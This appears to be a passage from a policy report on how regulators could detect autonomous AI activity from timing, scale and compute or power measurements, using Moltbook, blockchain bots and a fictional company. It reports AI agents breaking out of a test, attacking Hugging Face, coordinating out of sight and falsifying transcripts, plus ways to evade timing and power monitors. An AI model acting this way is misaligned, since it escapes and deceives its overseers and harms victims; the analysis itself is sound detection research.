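Regular posting on Moltbook may reflect little more than OpenClaw's settings. Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues (2026), in *Form Without Function*, report that OpenClaw's scheduler wakes an agent every 30 minutes by default, and that Moltbook's instructions told agents to check the site at the same interval. This might explain why the accounts classed as autonomous in Li's results posted a median of 11.3 times a day, although a four-hour cycle allows only six checks.

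Moltbook could also change the behaviour of thousands of agents at once by editing a file they all read. Zerhoudi and colleagues identified six such changes in 40 days, and daily posts roughly halved after one in March. A regulator might see something similar if many companies bought the same AI software. If those companies all switched to a new payment time on the same date, an update from their supplier would be a more likely explanation than an agreement among their AI systems.

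A schedule can also be a person's deliberate choice. *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers set their own Moltbook agents to run every 20 minutes for a week. When a session failed, they restarted it by hand, sometimes more or less often than the schedule required, to keep the total on target. Someone who saw only the posts could not have told which sessions the researchers had started by hand.

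The most machine-like timing on Moltbook came from accounts that Li attributes to human manipulation. Four accounts wrote 131,399 comments, about a third of those collected in the first part of the study, and nearly all of them on one day. When two of the four commented on the same post, the median gap between their comments was 12 seconds. Li concludes that one person was probably running a script, though the comments varied more than that explanation would suggest. Another account posted 6,705 comments, most often three seconds apart.

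None of this affected the autonomy figures, which excluded comments. But very regular timing therefore counts as evidence of autonomy in one part of the paper and of a human using a script in another. A regulator examining a company's accounts would have no equally simple way to decide which interpretation applied.

### Why irregular timing is weaker evidence

Agents can have irregular timing for many reasons that have nothing to do with a person. Lewis (2026), in *Autoreflection*, lists several. Another account may mention the agent and trigger an immediate reply. The site's posting limit may force the agent to retry later. The owner's laptop may shut down, or the owner may run out of credit with the model provider. An agent may also wake on time and choose not to post. Lewis, a philosopher, concludes that regular timing can settle the question, but irregular timing is only evidence.

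Regular timing can be much stronger evidence for software than irregular timing is against it. Suppose, for illustration, that 30 per cent of accounts run by software have very regular timing, compared with 1 per cent of accounts that people operate by hand. Regular timing is then 30 times more probable under software. Irregular timing appears in 70 per cent of software accounts and 99 per cent of manual ones, a likelihood ratio of about 0.7. If an investigator starts by giving an account at Halden a 20 per cent chance of being run by software, regular timing raises that to 88 per cent, while irregular timing lowers it only to 15 per cent.

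Other work on Moltbook supports the second half of this argument. Zerhoudi and colleagues trace three abrupt site-wide shifts in activity to changes in the site's instructions. In one, on 11 and 12 February, posts rose to 148,897 a day while comments fell below 10,000. A change like that could disrupt the regular timing of an agent that nobody had prompted. *Let There Be Claws* (Price, AlMuhanna and colleagues, 2026) found that more than half of the posts in the site's first twelve days appeared within the six busiest hours of the day. Owners may have been awake and prompting their agents at those hours, or that may just be when their computers were on. The paper concludes that public records alone cannot settle how much of the activity came from human prompting and how much from the agents.

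Lewis identifies machines mainly by their speed. An agent called eudaemon_0 wrote 6,224 comments in eleven days, almost half of them within five seconds of the one before. In one case, comments of 704 and 763 characters appeared less than a thousandth of a second apart, faster than anyone can type. Yet the intervals were far from regular. They averaged two and a half minutes, but so many were only seconds long that their coefficient of variation must have been at least 0.9. If Li's cut-offs had covered comments, this agent would not have counted as autonomous.

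Lewis argues that these patterns rule out human puppeteering. They do rule out a person typing each comment into the site, but a person could have told the agent which threads to answer, or software could have prepared the comments earlier and released them together. Speed and regularity are evidence about how the comments reached the site, but they don't show who decided to have them written.

### Separating software from people on Ethereum

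Researchers used timing to look for bots on blockchains well before AI agents had wallets. Ethereum publicly records the time of every transaction, and one person can open any number of wallets. *Detecting Bot Activity in the Ethereum Blockchain Network* (Zwang, Somin and colleagues, 2018) measured the time between each wallet's consecutive transactions and combined the results for the whole network. Longer gaps were rarer, following a smooth pattern that also appears in many human activities, but certain exact gaps appeared far more often than the pattern predicted.

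One such spike was at 24 hours, and others were at multiples of 24 hours. Many of the transactions in these spikes were payments by mining pools, groups that share computing power and divide the proceeds. Another spike, at 1,032 minutes, appeared only on 18 May 2018 and came from wallets collecting free tokens in a promotion. Zwang and colleagues assumed that bots had made the transactions in the spikes. The assumption was reasonable because many of the transactions also had the same value or destination, but the researchers did not test it on wallets whose operators were known.

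Niedermayer, Saggese and Haslhofer (2024), in *Detecting Financial Bots on the Ethereum Blockchain*, tested their method against labelled examples. They took all 270 addresses that had sent transactions in two consecutive blocks, the batches in which Ethereum records transactions. Two people independently labelled each address as human or bot, and a third settled the 31 cases that needed a tie-breaker. The final labels were 133 human and 137 bot. They then calculated 83 features for each address from about two weeks of transactions in September 2022 and used them to train several classifiers.

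The best classifiers were right about 83 per cent of the time, with a confidence interval of 77 to 88 per cent for one of them. Of the five features that influenced that classifier most, four concerned time or activity:

- how evenly an address spread its transactions over the hours of the day;
- how many transactions it sent over the whole period;
- how often it sent them while it was active;
- the length of its longest pauses, averaged over two-day periods, since people have to sleep and bots do not.

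The fifth was the highest fee the address had offered for a transaction. The spread of the intervals between transactions, on which the coefficient of variation is based, was among the 83 features but not among the top five. The 83 per cent figure is therefore the accuracy of many features combined, not of regular timing alone.

The same classifier caught 77 per cent of the bots and, judging by its other scores, wrongly flagged about 12 per cent of the human addresses, which gives a likelihood ratio of a little over 6. Half of the addresses in the sample were bots, but if only 5 per cent of the accounts in a regulator's files were bots, a flagged account would have about a 25 per cent chance of being one.

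Even these results may somewhat overstate how well the classifier works. The people who labelled the addresses had graphs and summary statistics of each address's activity to guide them, so the classifier may partly have learned to copy their judgement. The sample also favoured very active addresses because it came from only two blocks, as Niedermayer and colleagues acknowledge. A company that makes twenty payments a month would give a classifier much less data.

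### What has changed since then

Niedermayer and colleagues count an address as a bot if software has sent at least one transaction from it without human oversight. In 2022, that software was mostly conventional automation, such as trading programs and the systems that move money in and out of exchanges. Today it could also be an AI agent choosing its own trades. The definition covers both, so these labels don't train a classifier to tell them apart.

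Long and Huang's more recent paper, *Manufactured Authenticity* (2026), makes more modest claims about what behaviour can reveal. They studied Pump.fun, a site on the Solana blockchain where anyone can create and sell a cryptocurrency token within seconds. People there can use trading bots, AI agents and text generators, often in combination. Long and Huang examined 996,834 tokens from 50,895 wallets that had each launched at least 15 tokens. They cite Li's work as a reason to look at timing, but they call the patterns they found only "automation-consistent" and do not claim to have identified who or what controlled a wallet.

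Long and Huang sorted the wallets into four groups by launch speed and by the text that accompanied each token. In the fastest group, the typical wallet launched 29 tokens per active day, with about five minutes between launches. Its launches were also concentrated in a narrow part of the day, roughly as if spread evenly over four hours. Long and Huang treat this concentration as a form of regularity, consistent with intensive production sessions.

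On Ethereum, however, activity spread evenly over the day suggested a bot, so a similar measure pointed in opposite directions in the two studies. Both readings make sense, because a trading bot may need to watch the market around the clock, while someone who runs a token-launching script for an afternoon will leave a short burst of activity. The typical wallet in the fastest Pump.fun group also had an observed history of only about a week, which would tend to limit how many hours of the day it covered. An investigator needs to know what kind of automation to expect before deciding whether activity concentrated in a few hours is suspicious.

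Long and Huang mainly worry that buyers misread visible activity as genuine interest. Tokens from wallets that relied on formulaic promotional text received at least one reply 71.6 per cent of the time, slightly more often than tokens from wallets with slower and more varied output, but fewer holders owned most of their supply. A busy discussion was therefore poor evidence that many independent people had bought the token. For the same reason, a regulator should be careful about treating a steady stream of orders as proof that Halden has real customers.

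Long and Huang suggest showing buyers how activity came about, such as how many tokens a wallet has launched in the past few days, without declaring the wallet a bot. Investigators could likewise report that payments left an account every hour for six weeks, which another person can check. Inferring that an AI controls the account requires much more evidence.

### What timing could tell a regulator about Halden

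The studies differ in what they compared and in how well they could check the answer:

| Study | Groups compared | Main timing evidence | Check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zwang and colleagues | Software and people | Exact gaps shared by many transactions | None on known cases |
| Niedermayer and colleagues | Software and people | Spread over the day, activity rate, longest pauses | 270 addresses labelled by hand |
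| Li | Unprompted and prompted AI agents | Coefficient of variation between posts | The shutdown |
| Long and Huang | Styles of launching tokens | Launch speed, spread over the day | No claim about who was in control |

None of them compared autonomous AI systems with conventional bots. Their results are also hard to apply to a company's accounts, because bank records may reflect someone else's payment schedule. If a card company pays Halden once a day, the deposits will look regular even if the sales were erratic. The 24-hour spikes on Ethereum similarly came from the payment schedules of mining pools. Order times and server logs would be better evidence, if the regulator can get them.

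Even with good logs, an autonomous system might not have the most regular record. If Halden's machines run a trading bot, it may act at the same minute every hour. If the director supervises a group of AI agents, they may run every four hours because he scheduled them to. But if the translation system has begun to take on outside work, it will presumably act when customers place orders, which they do at irregular times. The autonomous system could then have the least regular record of the three, and a regulator who took regularity as a sign of autonomy would suspect the trading bot first.

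Timing could be more useful for finding linked accounts. The 12-second gaps on Moltbook were good evidence of coordination because they recurred on hundreds of posts. If five companies repeatedly moved money within seconds of one another for no business reason, a regulator would have grounds to look for a common controller. This would matter under a cap on AI wealth because an AI might split its holdings among several companies. But five unrelated businesses that use the same payroll service could produce the same pattern, so the regulator would have to rule that out first.

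When activity follows a regular schedule, some program must be starting it, and investigators can also look for that program. Its settings or logs may show who created the schedule and when, which would be much better evidence of a person's involvement than the regularity of the payments.

Anyone who expects an investigator to examine timing can change it. Li argues that a steady four-hour rhythm is hard to fake because a person would have to keep it up for days. But a scheduling program can do this easily, and Li acknowledges in the paper's limitations section that operators could time their prompts this way. Software can also act at uneven intervals, and an AI that hired people through an online marketplace to carry out its tasks would leave a record that reflects those people's working hours. Within days, the four Moltbook accounts behind the 12-second gaps switched to posting comments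 in near-simultaneous batches and then almost stopped. Timing analysis will therefore tend to catch careless operators, and a regulator should give an ordinary-looking record very little weight when the people or systems behind it had a strong reason to hide.

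## What do the scale and thoroughness of activity show?

The amount of work behind an activity is probably harder to disguise than its timing. If a company with no staff produces as much varied work as fifty people, it has almost certainly automated something. But high volume is weak evidence about who chose the aims. It didn't show who was responsible in either of two well-documented cases of large-scale AI activity, one that people directed and one that nobody ordered. Both cases are computer intrusions, so a regulator investigating financial activity has to extrapolate from them.

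### What the experts predicted

In *Signals in the Noise*, Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues (2026) asked how outsiders might detect an AI system that has escaped human control. They reviewed research on intelligence gathering, cybersecurity and AI safety, and interviewed 14 unnamed practitioners. From this work they compiled a list of twelve observable traces, from chat transcripts that users post online to a company's procurement records.

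One chapter describes how autonomous AI activity might differ from activity that people direct. It sorts the possible signatures into three groups and rates how feasible it would be to detect each.

| Group | Examples | Feasibility |
|---|---|---|
| Timing | Tasks finished in milliseconds, activity that never stops | Low, because an advanced AI could imitate human timing |
| Decisions | One actor running a whole operation alone, routes no person would take, secret cooperation between AI agents | Medium, because single steps look normal and only the whole sequence stands out |
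| Outputs | Far more work than the task needs, great skill spent on a small goal, no trail of criminal suppliers | High |

Only three of the experts assessed these groups: a cybersecurity professional, a researcher who models threats and an AI safety researcher. All three considered outputs the most reliable group, but the individual signatures have less support than this agreement suggests. Bollinger and colleagues report that the experts consistently endorsed excessive thoroughness and disproportionate skill, but they describe only one expert's reasoning on thoroughness and two experts' on skill. Only the threat researcher suggested missing suppliers as a signature.

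"High" is also a judgement rather than a measured success rate. When the study came out in June 2026, the researchers knew of no confirmed case of an AI attacking anyone on its own, so they could not test the signatures on one. Security teams do not normally record whether an attack involved AI, because knowing this does not help them stop it. A regulator therefore cannot turn "high" into a likelihood ratio, since it might mean that a signature is twice as common in autonomous activity or fifty times as common.

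Some of the other interviewees doubted the whole approach. A software engineer thought it futile to look for technical differences between agents and people, since both increasingly use the same devices and channels. He or she recommended investigating agents as if they were human. A security engineer said that years of attempts to flag unusual behaviour automatically had failed, and that descriptions of known threats, written by people, had worked better. A tax authority would struggle to use such descriptions because it has no known cases of autonomous AI to describe.

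The experts also questioned the line between human and AI activity. The cybersecurity professional pointed out that his own work had always gone through machines, long before chatbots. The AI safety researcher expected many incidents to involve both, with a person setting a broad task and an AI carrying it out by means nobody had authorised.

### Three signatures and their financial equivalents

The argument for treating over-thoroughness as a sign of AI activity is that people have limited time and patience, so they stop when a job is good enough. In the cybersecurity professional's example, a person hiding what a program does might disguise one function and rename a few variables, whereas an AI might disguise the entire program. Bollinger and colleagues also cite a coding agent at Amazon's cloud business that was given a routine change to make but deleted and rebuilt a whole working environment,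 causing a 13-hour outage.

None of the experts discussed company accounts, so applying these signatures to them is an extrapolation. To hide a payment of €40,000, Halden's director might forge one invoice. An AI might add a contract, delivery records and two years of emails with the invented customer, and do the same for a payment of €12. But complete records are also normal at an honest company with good accounting software, so investigators would have to show that the documents were false and that a forger could have hidden the payment with far fewer.

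Skill is out of proportion to the goal when, for example, an attack worthy of a government agency is used on a target that barely matters. The financial equivalent might be an elaborate structure that saves almost nothing. Suppose Halden sends €36,000 a year of undeclared income through eight companies in four countries, and each company costs €2,000 a year to maintain. At a tax rate of 25 per cent, the scheme saves €9,000 a year and costs €16,000. A person hiding income for profit probably wouldn't keep it going. An AI would pay the same fees, but it might accept the loss if its purpose was to stay below a cap on its wealth.

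There are more ordinary explanations. The director may have bought a bad scheme from an adviser, or he may expect the income to grow. Investigators may also have found only a tenth of the money, in which case the structure easily pays for itself. They can identify a mismatch between skill and goal only if they know the goal, and people who hide income usually hide its size and purpose too.

The absence of suppliers is perhaps the weakest of the three signs. Human attackers often buy stolen passwords or rent equipment from other criminals, and those dealings leave traces. An AI could do all the work itself. In a tax case, the equivalent would be a complicated scheme with no accountant, lawyer or company-formation agent. But the director could have paid an adviser in cash, and plenty of people evade tax without any help. Even an AI would still need a bank or payment service and, under current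 law, a person to sign for the company.

### A campaign that people directed

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes an operation that used the company's AI model, Claude, against about 30 organisations, including large technology companies and government agencies. A handful of the intrusions succeeded. Anthropic blamed a group sponsored by the Chinese state, and SecureWorld's *Anthropic* (2025) reports that the company had "high confidence" in this attribution.

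Anthropic estimated that Claude carried out 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work and that people contributed 10 to 20 per cent of the total effort. People chose the targets, approved the move from exploring a network to attacking it, and decided which data to take. In one example, Claude worked for one to four hours and a person for two to ten minutes. In another, Claude worked for two to six hours and a person for five to twenty minutes. People therefore accounted for about 1 to 14 per cent of the working time in these examples, so someone who examined a random stretch of the activity would usually have seen Claude working alone.

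Anthropic inferred the AI's share of the work from the pace and volume of requests, which peaked at several per second. It also noticed that Claude was reading much more data than it wrote, which suggested it was analysing stolen material rather than explaining things to a person. The report does not show how Anthropic calculated the share as 80 to 90 per cent, and no outsider appears to have checked the figure.

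The evidence of human involvement came instead from the operators' exchanges with Claude. They told it that they worked for legitimate security firms and were testing defences, gave it targets, reviewed its findings and authorised the next stage. The report does not set out the proof for each of these steps, but Anthropic could see how customers used its model. The organisations under attack presumably saw only the results. If they had judged by volume, they might well have concluded that no person was in charge.

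Anthropic calls much of this activity autonomous because Claude worked for hours without help. For a regulator deciding whom to hold responsible, it was human-directed AI activity because people set the aims and approved the essential steps. Halden's activity would also be human-directed if its director spent ten minutes a day approving the work of AI agents that ran continuously.

### An intrusion that nobody ordered

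In July 2026, Hugging Face discovered an intruder in its systems. Its staff used an AI model to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events in hours instead of days. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, concluded that an autonomous system of AI agents had carried out the intrusion from start to finish. The company could not name the model or the operator.

Hugging Face was right about the agents, but "autonomous" could only mean that no person was carrying out each step. The intruders were the OpenAI agents that had broken out of their test, and nobody had sent them to Hugging Face. Hugging Face had wondered whether the attacker had bypassed a commercial model's safeguards or used a model that anyone can download, and both possibilities suggest a person who had chosen to attack with AI. The events it recorded were compatible both with such a person and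 with agents that nobody had sent.

Other clues besides volume suggested that AI was involved. The disclosure mentions software that looked like a framework for AI security research. According to SANS, a cybersecurity training organisation, the records were also full of "agent monologues" and test code that resembled malicious software. A program's written reasoning is much better evidence of an AI than a large number of events, although a person could plant such text. In a company's files, the equivalent might be notes that explain each payment but aren't addressed to anyone. These would suggest that an AI had kept the books, but not that it had decided what to buy.

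Hugging Face later reconstructed about 17,600 actions taken between 9 and 13 July, according to *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026). It could do this partly because it had recovered some of the agents' own logs. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* gives 7,677 actions for the busiest day. Sixteen people could have matched that day's count by each taking one action a minute for eight hours, and a simple script could have issued as many commands in minutes.

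The figures also depend on what one counts. Hugging Face grouped the 17,600 actions into about 6,280 clusters and wrote of a single "agent". METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, examined the same events from OpenAI's side in its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). It found that roughly 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. The recovered actions average about 25 for each of those 700 agents, a number one person could manage in an afternoon.

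So the victim's records were enough to reasonably estimate how much had happened, but not how many agents had done it. Under a cap per agent, a regulator that found €700,000 would need to know whether it belonged to one agent or to 700, and could not tell from the number of transactions.

### How OpenAI identified its own agents

OpenAI did not recognise the intrusion as its own when Hugging Face announced it. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) uses a talk OpenAI gave in August to reconstruct what happened next. On 16 July, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI. Three days later, a security alert led OpenAI to investigate unusual activity in its own systems. It found login credentials for Hugging Face, and on 20 July it asked Hugging Face to cancel them. Hugging Face replied that it already had, because the intruder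 had used them. OpenAI realised only then that the two companies were investigating the same incident.

OpenAI (2026) publicly named its own models on 21 July, five days after the disclosure and twelve days after the start of the activity that Hugging Face reconstructed. The identification came from matching specific credentials in two sets of records. Neither set would have been enough alone, and counting more events would not have helped. A regulator could look for the same kind of match, such as a payment reference that appears in both Halden's server logs and the records of an undeclared account.

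Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI had earlier failed to act on several signs that its models were breaking out of their test environments. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), one internal team saw some of this behaviour in late May, but the managers who dealt with a related incident in early July did not understand its significance. If a leading AI company can overlook hundreds of its own agents, Halden's director could sincerely deny knowing what his translation system was doing. An investigator therefore could not infer from his denial that the system was idle, or from its activity that he was lying.

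The identification also depended on OpenAI's willingness to come forward. Hugging Face had reported the intrusion to law enforcement, but there is no sign that anyone outside OpenAI had traced it by 20 July. An operator with undeclared income would have much less reason to come forward.

### How well did the predictions hold up?

Bollinger and colleagues published their study on 23 June, about two weeks before the intrusion, so they could not have fitted their signatures to it. The 2025 campaign is a useful comparison because people directed it. The last column is a judgement about a large, well-funded group with ordinary software but no AI.

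| Predicted signature | 2025 campaign | 2026 intrusion | Would a well-staffed human group fit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faster than people can work | Yes | Yes | Yes, with scripts |
| One actor runs the whole operation | Mostly, but people approved key stages | Yes, counting the agents together | Yes, if it needs no outside help |
| Routes that no person would take | None reported | No, the sequence was fairly standard | Not applicable |
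| Secret cooperation between AI agents | No, people set the agents up to cooperate | Yes, but visible mainly to OpenAI | From outside, it would look like teamwork |
| Far more work than needed | Unclear | Yes in effort, no in what the agents took | Yes, with enough money |
| Great skill, small goal | No, the targets were valuable | Yes | Unlikely, unless it had a hidden purpose |
| No trail of criminal suppliers | Largely | Apparently | Yes |

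The study's prediction about thoroughness was half right. It had suggested that people would go for specific files, while an autonomous AI would tend to consume everything available. Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*, reports that most of the 17,600 actions failed and that the agents kept trying other approaches. But they were selective about what they took, and the only customer content they accessed at Hugging Face was five datasets, all apparently connected with their test. A regulator who expected an AI to take everything would have missed this case. A Hugging Face employee also said publicly that whenever the agents issued a destructive command to the cloud service, they asked for a simulation of it.

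Failed attempts are also harder to find in financial cases. A server can record every failure, but a company's books mostly record what succeeded. If an AI applied to 200 banks for Halden and two accepted, the books would show two ordinary bank accounts. The other 198 applications would be evidence of unusual persistence, but they would be spread across the files of 198 banks.

The most successful prediction was that the skill shown would be out of proportion to the goal. OpenAI described the models' abilities as state of the art and their objective as a "rather narrow testing goal". The mismatch looks even larger in its later account, because most of the agents already had the answer they needed. They kept attacking Hugging Face, for no gain in score, because they wrongly believed that the scoring system would reject that answer. METR likewise concluded that they were mainly trying to find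 out how the scoring worked, which a criminal group would hardly have spent days on.

However, much of this came from records that only OpenAI held. Hugging Face believed the agents wanted to steal the test solutions, a sensible guess from what it could see. It did have one good clue, because its co-founder Thomas Wolf noticed that the intruder was looking through cybersecurity datasets and not for anything a human attacker could sell, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face*. But a foreign intelligence service or a rival researcher might have wanted those datasets too.

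The lack of criminal suppliers fits both cases, so it doesn't help tell them apart. The agents in July used credentials that other people had left exposed and free public web services, and the published accounts mention no purchases from criminals. The people behind the 2025 campaign also relied mostly on free, publicly available software. When an AI does the work, criminal suppliers may no longer be needed, whether or not anyone controls the AI.

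The agents' decisions were fairly ordinary. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* attributes the novelty to the speed and autonomy of the operator, "human or model", rather than to its moves. The agents cooperated in secret, as the threat researcher had thought they might, and they divided up the work as a company does. One agent handed out hundreds of assignments, and others passed tasks on in turn. From outside, 700 coordinated agents may look more like a large human organisation than a single clever machine.

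One intrusion is a weak test. The agents had been given a hacking task with reduced safeguards, and nobody had asked them to earn money or file a tax return. More importantly, a likelihood ratio also requires cases in which people were in charge, and the 2025 campaign provides only one. From these two cases, we can say at most that disproportionate skill was the clearest outward difference between them.

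### Criminal organisations, ordinary software and varied work

Volume alone provides almost no evidence of AI, because large criminal groups and conventional software also produce a great deal of activity. Kaspersky's *Lessons from the Hugging Face breach caused by OpenAI agents* points out that some ransomware gangs, which lock up a victim's data and demand payment, can break in within hours without AI. It adds that the many records left by an AI's failed attempts can alert defenders or hide the actions that matter. In finance, a conventional trading bot may place 50,000 orders a day.

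The volume of activity is more useful as evidence when investigators also consider how varied the work is and how many people were available to do it. Ordinary software is good at repeating the same task, while people can do varied work but take time and expect wages. Suppose Halden, which declares no employees, sent customers 12,000 individually written replies in a month, and each would take a person ten minutes. That is 2,000 hours of work, or about twelve or thirteen full-time employees. If a sample shows that the replies are not filled-in templates, conventional software becomes an unlikely explanation.

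Undeclared workers remain a likely explanation. Halden might employ a dozen people off the books or use a contractor abroad, which would be ordinary evasion or no offence. Investigators could look for wages, contractors' invoices and staff logins before concluding that an AI wrote the replies. Even a firm conclusion would show only that the replies were automated. The director might have asked for every one, as people asked for Claude's work in 2025.

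To decide whether the activity was autonomous, investigators need the instructions and approvals behind it. In the Hugging Face case, the evidence included the agents' recorded reasoning, in which some of them noted that the attack was probably unauthorised but carried on. Such records deserve some caution, because METR found that agents had falsified small parts of about 7 per cent of the transcripts it evaluated, and it had to leave much of its analysis to AI agents that it considered often unreliable. At Halden, investigators would start with the translation system's instructions. If these were to accept any paid work, the director had set the aim. If they limited the system to shop catalogues and it took other jobs anyway, the case for autonomy would be much stronger.

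Scale helps least in identifying who or what was behind the activity. Anthropic and OpenAI both ran the models in question, and their findings came from records that the victims did not have. Halden's investigators might be able to get similar records from the company that supplies its AI. But if the system used a freely downloadable model on Halden's own machines, no supplier would have a record of its instructions, and the logs on those machines might be the only ones.

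## What do computing and electricity use show?

AI systems need chips and electricity. Measurements of computing and power can show that a site is using its chips heavily, and sometimes what kind of work the chips are doing. These measurements are poor evidence of whether a person or an AI system chose that work, because both use the same chips.

Most of the relevant research also has a different purpose. It comes from people who want to enforce international limits on training, the process that creates an AI model, and need to know whether an inspector could spot a hidden training run. A business run by an AI would mostly do inference, which means running a trained model to produce outputs. Most of these studies treat inference as the honest operator's activity.

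### Where can investigators measure?

Investigators could look at the grid, the data centre, the cloud account or the individual machine. On the grid, a power company knows how much electricity each site draws. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) used published figures to work out how large a computing site must be before an outsider could recognise it. They assume about 1 kilowatt for each chip as powerful as an NVIDIA H100, a common AI chip.

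A site with 10,000 such chips draws about 10 megawatts day and night. A power company would notice that, but smelters, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines have similar loads. American officials have identified 137 cryptocurrency mining sites with a combined capacity of 10,275 megawatts, or 75 megawatts each on average. A site with 1,000 chips uses about as much power as a large hospital or a cold store. A site with 100 chips draws 100 kilowatts, similar to each of millions of mid-sized American businesses.

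Satellite images have a similar limit. Large data centres need cooling towers or big chiller plants, which look odd on a small building, but a hundred chips fit in a 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an image classifier that found every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all the smaller ones, although there were only four of those.

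The furniture warehouse that draws 400 kilowatts day and night falls in this unremarkable range. Its electricity use would have raised no questions if the owner had declared a cold store instead of furniture. An owner who generated his own electricity would not appear in the power company's records.

A fast meter at a data centre can detect changes in power use that happen within a second and depend on what the chips are doing. But the meter measures the whole building, which may serve hundreds of customers.

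The cloud provider knows which chips each account rented, for how long, and who paid. If the customer rents a ready-made model, the model's provider may also log every request, though Bollinger and colleagues note that some business customers can switch this off. When the AI is built into another company's product, that company holds the detailed records and the customer sees a filtered version. Halden's director may therefore be unable to hand over the logs of his translation system.

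To examine an individual machine, investigators can clamp a probe around a power cable, read the chip's built-in sensors or copy the files and logs. The chip's maker is little help because, as *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (2026) points out, it can no longer see how people use a chip once it has shipped. The paper explores whether an outsider could give a chip test tasks and infer from its timing and memory use how busy it is. If this worked, it would show that the chip was in use, but not who was using it or why.

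| Level | Main records | What they would add at Halden |
|---|---|---|
| Grid | A site's electricity use | Nothing, because the chips are in the cloud provider's data centre |
| Data centre | Rapid changes in power | Very little, unless the provider can isolate Halden's machines |
| Cloud account | Chips, hours, payments, sometimes requests | When the extra computing began and what type of chip it used |
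| Machine | Current, sensor readings, files, logs | The kind of work, and possibly the instructions behind it |

### How large is one hidden AI system?

A cybersecurity director told Bollinger and colleagues that a system as capable as the leading models needs at least eight to sixteen chips in a standard configuration, and 72 or more for some designs. One of the treaty proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare would start monitoring at sixteen H100s. By their rule of thumb, sixteen chips draw about 16 kilowatts, so a figure of 20 kilowatts leaves some room for cooling and other equipment.

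Suppose the world's data centres used 485 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2025, an average demand of about 55 gigawatts. One 20-kilowatt installation would account for about one part in 2.8 million of that demand, and about 28,000 of them would make up 1 per cent. At 16 kilowatts each, it would take about 35,000.

Even 28,000 hidden installations would be hard to detect, because they would add only about 1 per cent to total data-centre electricity demand. If that demand grew by 10 per cent a year, ordinary growth would add as much in about five weeks. Official figures are also much too imprecise to show a 1 per cent difference. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate, made with only 70 per cent confidence, that the world has between 335 and 1,325 data centres above 10 megawatts.

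National totals are not much better. In a country whose data centres draw 1 gigawatt on average, one installation accounts for one part in 50,000 of the total. If statisticians know that total to within 5 per cent, 2,500 installations could fit within the margin of error. A national figure could reveal a large new industry, but not whether a few hundred AI systems are working for themselves.

Rented computing may leave no gap in the electricity figures. If a chip costs €3.40 an hour to rent (an invented price), Halden's unexplained €40,000 a month pays for sixteen chips running around the clock. The cloud provider buys the chips' electricity and correctly declares it as data-centre use, so the discrepancy exists only in Halden's accounts.

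Counting chips has the same weakness as measuring electricity use. Epoch AI, a research organisation, traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that further work could trace many of the rest, leaving around a million unaccounted for, enough for more than 60,000 installations of sixteen chips each. The owner of a chip also may not know what a customer runs on it.

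### Can measurements separate training, inference and mining?

Training takes about three times as much computation as inference for the same amount of text. In inference, data passes through the model once to produce each piece of output. Training adds a second pass to work out how the model should change, then updates the model's numbers. When many chips train one model together, they alternate between calculating and exchanging results roughly once a second, so the whole site's power use rises and falls.

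In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a probe around the power cables of a single NVIDIA H200 chip, trained a classifier on the recordings, and tested it on AI models that were not in its training data. In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) used the sensors built into nine models of NVIDIA chip, which report power, temperature, memory use and similar readings once a second. A classifier trained on eight of those chip models recognised undisguised training on the ninth more than 99 per cent of the time.

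*Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) looked for the once-a-second rhythm in whole data centres, allowing for drift. All its measurements were simulated. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) instead recorded one H200 chip doing the work its operator had declared, then flagged anything that looked different.

| Study | Test conditions | Success | Errors |
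|---|---|---|---|
| Gargiulo and Kulp | 930 recordings of five seconds each | Sorted 97% correctly into training, inference and non-AI work | Caught only 48–88% of the best-disguised training, or at least 98% with an extra rule |
| Rahman and Tajdari | 1,404 runs, about 117 chip-hours | Separated training from everything else with 98.2% accuracy | Flagged 3.06% of other work as training; caught 43–87% of the best-disguised training |
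| Kimpson and colleagues | Simulated five-minute recordings | Caught at least 96% of undisguised training | Set to 1% false alarms per recording |
| Kimpson | 23.4 hours of recordings | Flagged at least 99.9% of training windows, disguised or not | One false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work |

These error rates would matter a great deal in routine use. Rahman and Tajdari's classifier caught 98.9 per cent of training, and it is about 32 times as likely to flag a chip that is training as one that is not. If only one chip in a hundred is training, the chance that a flagged chip is training is still only 25 per cent. A false-alarm rate of 1 per cent per five-minute recording means about three false alarms a day at each site. Kimpson and colleagues cut false alarms to about one site in a thousand by combining a day's recordings into a single test.

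Mining is harder to assess. It accounted for 36 of Rahman and Tajdari's 1,404 runs, and their accuracy figure groups it with inference as "not training". An investigator who suspects either an AI business or an illicit mine needs to tell mining and inference apart. Gargiulo and Kulp's three-way classification is closer to what is needed, because it separates inference from 25 kinds of non-AI activity, one of which was an idle chip. But it used a single chip and fairly small models, with 4 billion to 21 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model).

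The measurements also need more access than a tax authority usually has. A probe has to sit on the cable inside the data centre. Built-in sensors need no probe, but an operator who controls the software could report false readings or replay old ones, so Rahman and Tajdari's results assume hardware that prevents tampering. The data-centre method needs at least two readings a second. When the simulated meter averaged each reading over a full second, detection fell to 32 per cent, so a billing meter that records consumption every half hour would be useless.

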